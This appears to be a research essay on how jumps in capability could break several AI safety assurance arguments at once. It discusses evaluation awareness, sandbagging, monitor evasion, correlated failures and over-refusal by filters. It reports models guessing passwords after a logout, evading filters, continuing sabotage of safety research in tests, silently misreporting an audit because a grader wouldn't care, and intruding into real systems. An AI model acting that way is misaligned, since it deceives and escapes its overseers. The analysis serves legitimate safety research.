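Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training raised a model's share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. They compared two other reasoning models with the same ordinary model, and these gave harmful answers 50.7% and 29.5% of the time. In their table, models that scored higher on GPQA gave harmful answers more often. If that pattern held generally, a single round of training could weaken both the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm and the argument that its safeguards would prevent it.

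Three models are too few to establish this, and all three had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on written-out solutions, which never include a refusal. This kind of training also damaged instruction following in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The damage to refusals may be the same kind of forgetting, in which case reasoning-focused reinforcement learning might cause less of it.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning first, on a set of adversarial questions. On questions about deception, its safety score was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. The parameters were identical in both modes, so the model had not forgotten anything. In another reasoning model, the reasoning and answer together scored lower on safety than the answer alone, which suggests that some of the harmful material is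 in the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users would avoid part of the problem.

Later safety training can repair much of the damage. Opus 5 reasons far better than any of these models, and it responded harmlessly to 96.3% of single harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. The weaker Opus 4.8 scored higher, at 97.5%, but that difference is small compared with the jump from 16.7% to 60.4%.

### Refusing harmless requests

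Refusal training can also make a model turn down requests it should answer, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. One can think of the model as estimating how harmful a request is and refusing when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. To refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, the model must estimate harm more accurately, and estimating harm is a skill.

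Opus 5's refusal threshold moved without any training. With no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), it refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. On the consumer site, where the instructions include advice on safety, it refused 0.47%, while the rate of harmful responses fell from 3.7% to 1.5%. The model also always reasons before answering on the site, which may account for some of the change. Opus 5.5's threshold may have moved the other way, since it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than the other models compared and refused malicious ones least often.

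These rates are low enough that training no longer causes much over-refusal in Anthropic's models. Filters now cause much more of it. Fable 5 refused about 0.01% of harmless requests without its filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that with them, it refused about 35% of the tasks on a test called Agents' Last Exam, after the filters flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity. The two tests used different questions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

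### Dispositions are not capabilities

A fair objection is that none of this bears on whether capabilities can be separated. Refusing is a tendency rather than a capability, and a person can clearly keep a skill while declining to use it. Refusal training therefore can't show that skill at exploits is separable from skill at programming, and its success shouldn't make anyone more optimistic about removing hazardous knowledge.

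But the three assurance arguments don't all depend on capabilities. The safeguard argument, and to some extent the propensity argument, depends on behavior that developers can train while ability stays nearly fixed. GPT-4's exam scores are evidence of this, as is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, where training away almost all refusals left general science scores intact.

This driver applies less to the propensity argument than to the safeguard argument, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish a harmless task hasn't received a harmful request to refuse. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and started guessing passwords. More training on refusing users' requests wouldn't obviously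 have prevented that.

Training a model's broader conduct may help, if the effect carries over to situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When a test put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though advising is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. Good behaviour in one area spread to others, which is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment.

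Training on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who trains on material resembling its own behavioural tests can therefore raise the score without improving the model's disposition, and the score is then no longer good evidence for a propensity argument.

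## Does the ability to recognise tests rise with other capabilities?

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, which weakens the evidence for a propensity argument. It may also do badly on dangerous tasks on purpose (sandbagging), which weakens the evidence for an inability argument. If the ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, rose in step with general capability, the evidence for both arguments would get weaker with each more capable model. Recent Claude models have become better at recognising tests, but not in proportion to their general capability, and among small open models the ability doesn't rise reliably with size. Some evidence suggests that training can hide the ability, but there is little evidence that training can remove it.

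Models' ability to recognise tests already affects assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often. The paper attributes the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues.

### Asking, reading and probing

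The most direct way to measure this ability is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models scored well above chance on this task. These results show that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

Researchers can also search what the model writes, especially its reasoning, for remarks about tests. This measures verbalised awareness and misses anything the model doesn't write down. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected three answers to each. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

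A probe looks for awareness in the model's activations instead. Heidari and colleagues reused 16 pairs of prompts from 2025 work by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gives a direction v, and the probe scores a new prompt x by how far its activations a(x) point that way:

v = average over pairs of (a_real − a_test),

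s(x) = a(x) · v / ‖v‖.

A high probe score means that the prompt looks like real use. A probe's accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe scores a random real prompt above a random test prompt. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and every model's best layer exceeded 0.7.

The probe may have detected differences in subject and style instead of awareness, since the real prompts came from a collection of user conversations and the test prompts came from MASK. Random directions separated the two sets less well, but the probe's direction could still track style. Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the result.

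The probe's and the judge's scores for individual prompts were barely correlated. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, about what random directions produced. Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the test side of the probe's direction as it wrote, the judge's score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, even though it doesn't predict when the model will mention them.

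Anthropic uses another tool, a model that translates activations into short descriptions. In one simulated conversation, a user pressed Mythos Preview to help buy highly enriched uranium. Mythos Preview declined and wrote only about nuclear proliferation, but its activations were translated as describing a safety evaluation. In Anthropic's automated audit, where another model tests Claude in simulated scenarios, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts of real coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. These descriptions can be wrong too, and the results of a separate probe matched them only weakly.

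### Model size

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness, as measured by a probe, rises smoothly with model size, following a power law across 15 open models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The paper excluded the Qwen models, which had not followed the trend, because of suspected exposure to benchmark questions. But it names only ten other models, not 15. The probe's score for one of the included models also changed substantially with the prompt template.

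In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 open models from three families, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek probed each model and asked it directly about the same 400 items, half from tests and half from real use. In two checks, Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test items.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
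| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Neither measure rises smoothly with size, and in Gemma 2 both fall. The two measures are also almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1 across the 11 models. Guessing would score 50% when asked, give or take about five points, so several of these models showed no ability to answer the question at all. (The smallest Llama gave a readable answer to only 60% of the items.)

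The pattern may be uneven partly because small and large models recognise tests in different ways. Singh and Chaudhary (*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, 2026) found that smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation. A single score for test recognition would then combine two abilities. All these models are also far weaker than the ones developers now write assurance arguments about.

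### Stages of training

Heidari and colleagues applied their probe to Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer has published versions from each stage of training. After pretraining alone, the models already separated test prompts from real ones to some extent. Supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer, and later stages hardly changed it.

The models' remarks about tests followed a somewhat different pattern. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after training on preferred answers and 6.1% after reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% with supervised fine-tuning and ended at 3.2%. Reasoning training may therefore make some models mention tests more often without making them better at recognising tests.

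During reinforcement learning on a much stronger model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured how often the model mentioned a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. This isn't quite evaluation awareness, since a model can consider how its work will be scored without concluding that the situation is fake. Such remarks appeared in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant after that. In alignment training tasks, the rate was about 5% at the end. As with Olmo 3, much of the tendency seems to have been there before reinforcement learning began.

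### Recent Claude models

The UK AI Security Institute asked five Claude models to tell real usage data from synthetic copies. Opus 4.7 was right 72% of the time, Mythos Preview 84%, Opus 4.8 86%, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 5 95%, according to results Anthropic reproduces. Excluding Mythos Preview, the models rank in the same order on capability indices.

The gains in accuracy don't match the gains in general capability, however. Opus 4.8 was only 1.4 points above Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's index, but its accuracy was 14 points higher. Mythos 5 was much more capable than Opus 4.8 but only two points more accurate. Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5, but its error rate was 5%, compared with 12% for Mythos 5. General capability probably helps, but something else seems to matter too, perhaps more exposure to text about tests or to AI-written text. The Institute gives no margins of error for these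 figures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The link with capability is even weaker for how often Claude models mention tests. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that it mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, although it could often still tell them from real use. Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, according to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, which attribute the rise mainly to more refusals and different wording. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, though it was less capable than recent Opus and Mythos models. Opus 5 mentioned them less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not identify why. Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models.

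Opus 5 was the best of the five models at recognising tests when asked, but it mentioned them unprompted less often than its recent predecessors did. A developer who looked only at those unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition was becoming less of a problem. On an expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that two rules counted the same receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would point this out. Descriptions of its activations then included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care. Its final answer double-counted the receipt without mentioning this.

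It is harder to tell how much recognising a test improves a model's behaviour. The Institute also placed models partway through a task in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research, and measured how often they continued the sabotage.

| Model | Recognised real data when asked | Continued the sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
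| Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Sabotage does not fall steadily down the table, which it should if recognition were the main cause of good behaviour. Recognition could still partly explain Opus 5's very low sabotage rate, and the Institute says it cannot rule this out.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In some transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, the activations represented a request as a fake scenario testing whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. Mythos 5 was significantly more likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to do something dangerous once convinced that it was in a simulation. If such a model recognises a test, the results could overstate how badly it behaves in real use, but the model would be dangerous if it mistook a real system for a simulation.

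### Deliberate underperformance

A model could undermine an inability argument only by recognising a capability test and deliberately failing it without getting caught. Anthropic looks for this by having another model read transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. In a sample of 850 Opus 5 transcripts, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research, that model flagged 18 as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had found a way to score extra points but decided not to use it, mostly because it would have been cheating. None of 800 Mythos 5.1 transcripts scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

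Finding no signs of underperformance in 800 random transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.4%, provided the model left visible signs whenever it underperformed. If it didn't, the rate could be far higher. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at avoiding detection and at controlling what its reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

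Fine-tuning on worked solutions is a better check than reading transcripts, because it trains the model to answer correctly whether or not it recognises the test.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can weaken a model's awareness of tests while it runs by subtracting the corresponding direction from its activations. Anthropic tried this on an early version of Mythos Preview, using directions for recognising tests, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when observed. This made remarks about tests rarer. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately but stayed below the normal rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with human misuse rose most, while power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

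Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test. But suspecting a test is similar to suspecting that a user means harm, so subtracting one may weaken the other, and a model that had become less suspicious in general would also cooperate more with misuse. Random directions had less effect, which suggests that the change was not just damage from the procedure. That control doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of suspicion, though.

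Singh and Chaudhary combined this approach with removing telltale features from the prompt. On 200 prompts that small models readily recognised as tests, the combination changed the models' behaviour about 71% of the time, more often than either method alone. Stronger interventions can break a model. At some settings, Heidari and colleagues got only empty answers from Qwen3-32B. Intervening can help an evaluator estimate how a model would behave if it didn't recognise a test, but the effect ends when the intervention does, so the developer still has a model that can recognise tests.

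### Can training lower it alone?

Training can stop a model from mentioning tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to leave a marker when it treated a prompt as a test, and to keep the subject out of its reasoning. It could still infer from cues in the prompt that it was being tested, almost as well as before this training. The change is selective, but it makes assurance harder, because a developer who penalised remarks about tests would get a better score for verbalised awareness and lose one of the few ways of noticing that the model recognises tests.

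Removing descriptions of tests from the training data would directly target the ability to recognise tests. The same paper cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) suggesting that the knowledge about evaluations that models acquire in training may make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. If so, removing that knowledge could lower a model's safety scores but make them better evidence of its safety.

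Filtering text about AI testing out of the pretraining data probably wouldn't remove the whole ability to recognise tests. A model can learn to tell real data from a synthetic copy mainly by learning what real requests look like, which doesn't require text about evaluations. A capable model can also detect that a fictional company or a conveniently unlocked server looks contrived. A developer could measure how much filtering helps by pretraining two copies of a model, one with text about AI testing and one without, and comparing how well they recognise tests that neither has seen.

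### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can change the test instead of the model. The UK AI Security Institute used new methods to make its simulated settings more realistic. Opus 5 mentioned tests at a rate of 9.8% in the main sabotage test and 2.8% in the version that started partway through, and the Institute credits the new methods for these low rates. When asked, though, Opus 5 could still reliably tell the Institute's tests from real use.

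Anthropic builds some of its audit scenarios from real sessions inside the company, but only sparingly. Too many would limit the audit to a few situations, and a session recorded with one model looks unnatural to another model. Flaws in the simulated computers can also reveal that a scenario is a test.

Even a perfect copy of a real situation can be recognisable, because the situations that most concern evaluators are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, that half of all tests offer a chance to sabotage safety research, and that one in 100,000 real conversations does. When the model meets such a chance, the odds that it is in a test are

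(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 50 to 1.

A model can infer that it is being tested without finding a flaw in the test if it has a rough idea of how often chances for serious misconduct arise in real work. Evaluators can make this less likely by testing milder misconduct that models often have the chance to commit, such as skipping a tedious check and reporting that it passed. But a model that is honest about tedious checks might still behave differently when the stakes are high.

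## Could developers keep the drivers apart, and what would that gain?

Developers can change some drivers without changing others much. For example, filtering pretraining data lowers knowledge of a field more than it lowers general ability, and refusal training can leave skill almost unchanged. Developers could use this separation to prevent one jump in general capability from invalidating all three assurance arguments. The gain depends on how likely the arguments are to fail together now and how often the separation would fail.

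### Arguments with several legs

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often support one claim with two or more different arguments, which they call legs. In the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, one leg for the protection software relied on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other relied on direct evaluation of the finished system. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) studied how much confidence this diversity adds.

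They treat a leg as evidence plus assumptions. Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim when the evidence is favourable and the assumptions are true, and let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. If false assumptions make the leg worthless, the total doubt is

α(1 − p) + p.

More evidence of the same kind lowers α but does nothing about p. A second leg can help with p, because the whole argument then collapses only if both sets of assumptions are false. If that happens with probability r, and the legs are equally good, the doubt is

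α(1 − r) + r.

(This is a cautious formula, since it gives no extra credit when two sound legs agree.)

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work through a case where α and p are both 0.1. One leg gives 81% confidence. A second leg raises this to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions fail independently (r = 0.01), but only to 85.5% if r is 0.05. It adds nothing if the assumptions are always false together (r = 0.1). Choosing legs whose assumptions fail together half as often as chance would predict raises confidence slightly further, to 89.55%, but each leg must then rely on weaker assumptions and so needs more evidence.

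They doubt that real assumptions are independent. Engineers who discover that one is false probably misunderstand the system in other ways too. Having many independent-minded experts doesn't guarantee safety either. They cite a study that found physicists around the world were overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

For a language model, the inability and propensity arguments may both depend on the model not recognising tests. If it does recognise them, both sets of results can mislead, and r is close to p. Good results on both kinds of test are then only slightly stronger evidence than good results on one.

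Adding a second leg to a safety argument can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with two legs, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification and a long run of tests without a failure. The specification might be wrong, and so might the oracle, which decides whether each test run was correct. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. In another, the proof alone raised confidence from 80.0% to 96.6% and 10,006 clean tests alone raised it to 99.96%, but the two together raised it to only 96.7%.

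The drop occurs because a successful proof makes a wrong specification more likely. The model is built on the assumption that any program will pass against a wrong specification, whereas in this example fewer than 1% would pass against a correct one. After the clean tests, the proof raised the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification mostly went with a wrong oracle, which would have missed any failures, so the clean tests became less convincing. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of these numbers may be unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would behave this way.

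Something similar could happen with a language model. Suppose a model that is excellent at programming scores close to zero on exploit writing and behaves perfectly in every test of its dispositions. The model may be well behaved, or it may recognise when it is being tested. If evaluators suspect the second, they also have reason to doubt the low exploit score, because the model may have failed on purpose. They could check by fine-tuning the model on worked exploits and testing it again.

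### Safety layers that fail together

In 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts that one bomb began its detonation process. Of its four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up disabled two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Multiplying the mechanisms' separate failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk, because one accident could disable several of them at once.

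Leonard Dung and Florian Mai apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten layers of protection each fail 10% of the time and do so independently, all ten fail at once in one case in 10 billion. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases. To see which scenario is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them.

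One condition is extreme or sudden progress in capability, which they think threatens at least four of the techniques. Human feedback is unreliable when the work is far beyond the raters' ability. Feedback from an AI model may fail if the model in training is suddenly much stronger than the one judging it. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, has the same problem. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who might eventually be unable to follow the arguments.

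Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques easiest to add to today's training, but they fail under almost the same conditions. The proposals that fail under the fewest conditions would also reduce performance the most. Debate and representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, compensate for most of each other's weaknesses, but nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

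Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. The techniques they consider all aim to make a model behave well, so they mostly support the propensity argument. A developer could combine several and still have only one of the three arguments. The study leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail under different conditions.

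### A worked example

Suppose that each of the three arguments has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that each argument's 5% includes a 3% chance that the next training run produces a jump in capability large enough to defeat all three. The probability that all three fail is then about 0.03, which is 240 times as high, even though each argument still has a 5% chance of failing.

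The developer then protects the inability argument from the jump, perhaps by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model. The argument still fails 5% of the time, but no more often after a jump than at other times. The probability that all three arguments fail together falls to about 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015. (Joint failures without a jump add only about 0.00002.) This is still 12 times what it would be if the three arguments failed independently, because a jump still makes the other two fail together.

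The shield may itself give way. If s is the probability that it does so in a jump, the probability of a joint failure is about

0.03 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.05].

| Chance that the shield gives way in a jump | Probability that all three arguments fail | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no shield) | 0.030 | None |
| 30% | 0.010 | 3 times |
| 10% | 0.0044 | 7 times |
| 5% | 0.0029 | 10 times |
| 0% | 0.0015 | 20 times |

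A shield that holds in 70% of jumps helps only about as much as cutting the chance of a jump from 3% to 1%. To make joint failure ten times less likely, it must hold in about 95% of jumps.

Adding a second imperfect shield can help more than improving the first. If the developer also shields the safeguard argument, and each shield breaks in 30% of jumps independently of the other, the probability of a joint failure is about 0.0034. If both shields break in the same jumps, the probability stays at about 0.009.

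The propensity argument contributes little against deliberate misuse by a person, so the developer effectively has only two arguments. The probability that both fail is 0.0025 if they are independent and about 0.030 with the shared jump. A perfect shield would return this probability to 0.0025.

All these probabilities are invented. The chance that a shield fails is especially hard to estimate, because it concerns models that nobody has trained yet. For exploit writing, 30% may well be optimistic, because Opus 5 was much better at it than Opus 4.8 even without deliberate cyber training.

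### How a developer could design for separation

A developer who wanted to keep the drivers apart would start by choosing one driver for each argument and an intervention to control it. The choice matters most for the inability argument. Weakness at long tasks is a bad choice because customers pay for models that are better at them. Lack of knowledge about a specific hazard is a better one, since most customers never need that knowledge. The table gives a possible design for the water-utility example and the results that would show the design had failed.

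| Argument | Driver | Intervention | Other drivers to measure | Result that would void the separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | Knowledge of exploits | Filter exploit text from pretraining and leave attack tasks out of later training | Refusals, test recognition | Exploit scores rise in step with general capability, or recover after brief fine-tuning |
| Safeguard | Reliability of refusals and monitors | Train refusals, and build monitors from a different model and fixed rules | Exploit skill, conduct as an agent | The monitors miss mainly the attacks that the model does best |
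| Propensity | Conduct as an agent | Train on broad principles instead of cases that resemble the tests | Test recognition, refusals | Misconduct rises sharply when evaluators suppress test recognition |

The developer then measures how each intervention affects all the drivers, using matched control copies. It should also combine them in one model, because two interventions that are harmless separately may interfere with each other. For instance, exploit filtering might leave a monitor built from the same model unable to recognise an exploit.

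Average scores can hide shared failures. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for a model that writes flawed code and another that checks it, and the same formula works for attacks and monitors. For an attack x, let b(x) be the probability that the model can carry it out and t(x) the probability that the monitor misses it. If the two events are independent for any given attack, the average probability of both is

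E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)).

The covariance is positive when the model's best attacks tend to be the ones the monitor misses. Suppose both probabilities are 2% for nine attacks in ten and 50% for the tenth. Each averages 6.8%, so the joint rate would be 0.46% if they were independent. The true rate is 2.5%, or 5.5 times as high. Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio, and a value of 1 means independence. A developer could estimate it from a few hundred varied attacks.

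The ratio may well be above 1 when the monitor is closely related to the model it checks. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues that found language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Buying a monitor from another company solves only part of the problem, because companies train on much of the same public text. Fixed rules, such as a program that blocks all outside connections, don't share a model's errors in the cases they cover.

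The developer would have to repeat all this at each scale, because the effects can change with model size. It might train matched pairs at three small sizes, use them to predict the effects at a fourth, and check the prediction before going on. A matched pair at full size would nearly double the cost of training, so the developer would probably have to extrapolate the final step from smaller models. That is a serious weakness, because extrapolation is likely to miss a sudden jump.

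Before they see the results, developers need to write down the conditions that would void the separation. Otherwise, a company with a release date to meet can explain away each bad result. Anthropic (2025) set a precedent in a pilot risk report, where it argued mainly from evidence about Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which its conclusions would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. If a new model fails a similar test of separation, the developer should stop relying on the inability argument and work out whether the other two arguments are enough.

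### Separate dimensions and overall capability in the Opus 5 card

Anthropic bases some arguments in the Opus 5 card on separate dimensions of capability and others on overall capability. In the cyber section, it distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them and sets its safeguards by that distinction.

The argument about new kinds of biological weapon also depends on a particular weakness in Opus 5. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, so Anthropic tried both on longer work. Each had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

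Three runs are very little evidence. Excessive checking is also a weak basis for an inability argument, because a better prompt, a human supervisor or the next round of training might fix it.

The conclusion about alignment risk relies on overall capability instead. Anthropic had already rated the risk from Fable 5 as very low. It gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no new worrying dispositions, and wasn't good enough at covert action to reduce confidence in the assessment. The small difference on Anthropic's capability index between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, isn't meaningful because their 95% intervals overlap almost completely (158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5).

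This shortcut is sensible if overall capability is what makes a model dangerous. But Opus 5 was worse at writing exploits than its overall score suggested, and a similar model could be better at hiding what it does than its score suggested. Anthropic checked this separately, and in two tests of covert sabotage, Opus 5 avoided detection more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also noted the model's elevated awareness of being evaluated, but thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined the conclusions.

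The propensity argument therefore contains an inability argument. Anthropic had similarly argued that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals and that it wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence that it had none. A jump in skill at deception would undermine both claims.

An argument by comparison also carries over any error in its baseline. The rating for Fable 5 traced back to an April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and considered them tolerable only at Mythos Preview's level of capability.

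Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Comparing the models' overall capability would not have revealed these incidents.

By then Anthropic had begun to disclose cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. That one mistake undermined all three arguments without any jump in capability, because the models already had the skill, testers often switch off cyber safeguards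 for such tests, and a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason for restraint. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### What separation could achieve

Separation would be most valuable just after a jump in capability, when developers know least about how the new model behaves and attackers are learning what it can do. It would help even if it covered only some dangers. Very few customers would notice if a model didn't know how to produce a particular pathogen, and an inability argument based on that gap could still hold after a jump that invalidated the other two arguments.

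Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model would also protect against ordinary mistakes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was already treating its recent models as able to help make such weapons, so it couldn't argue that they lacked the ability. A model without the relevant knowledge would have been less dangerous during those eleven months.

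Suppressing an ability also keeps tests of it informative. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that seems more powerful than Mythos 5. According to Axios, the company was less confident in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. If training holds exploit skill down, scores stay low enough for tests to detect a rise. A developer would then see the suppression weakening before it failed, provided the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

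These advantages apply best to factual knowledge about weapons, and much less to cyber skill.

### Practical and commercial obstacles

Many dangerous abilities are also useful. Anthropic let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code because its customers wanted to write more secure programs, and a security company will pay for a model that can show a flaw is real by exploiting it. A developer could sell a restricted version to the public and the full version only to vetted users. The inability argument would then cover only the restricted version. Someone could steal the full version, and the developer's own staff would probably use it. Anthropic sees much of the risk from misaligned models in that kind of internal use. Selling two versions would still be safer than selling the full one to everyone, because most misuse has to start with a model the public can use.

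General reasoning can also let a model rebuild a skill it lacks, as apparently happened with exploits in Opus 5. This suggests that separation only delays the problem, and that the delay shrinks with each generation of models. That seems true of programming but less true of biology, where much of the knowledge comes from laboratory work. Even a few months' delay in cyber skill would give defenders time to fix flaws, but a developer who treated the delay as permanent would be worse off than one who had never relied on it.

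Tools can supply knowledge that training left out, as browsing did for gpt-oss in biology. If the developer filters what the tools return, the inability argument depends on that filter. Any jump in capability that helps attackers get past filters would then weaken both the inability argument and the safeguard argument, which separating the drivers was meant to prevent. Cutting off web access for hazardous subjects would be safer but would make the model less useful.

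Competition may be the hardest obstacle. A company that leaves out abilities or delays a release loses customers to one that doesn't. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its cyber capabilities, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be first to artificial general intelligence if it were the only company not to pause. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid safety methods that greatly reduce performance, and suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such methods instead.

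However, the cost depends on what the developer removes. Leaving out details of weapons production should cost almost nothing in sales, while leaving out computer security could cost a lot. Separation can even make up for lost sales if it lets the developer loosen its filters and so refuse fewer legitimate requests. Where the loss would be large, a rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage. The rule would have to cover open-weight models, because an attacker needs to download only one unfiltered model.
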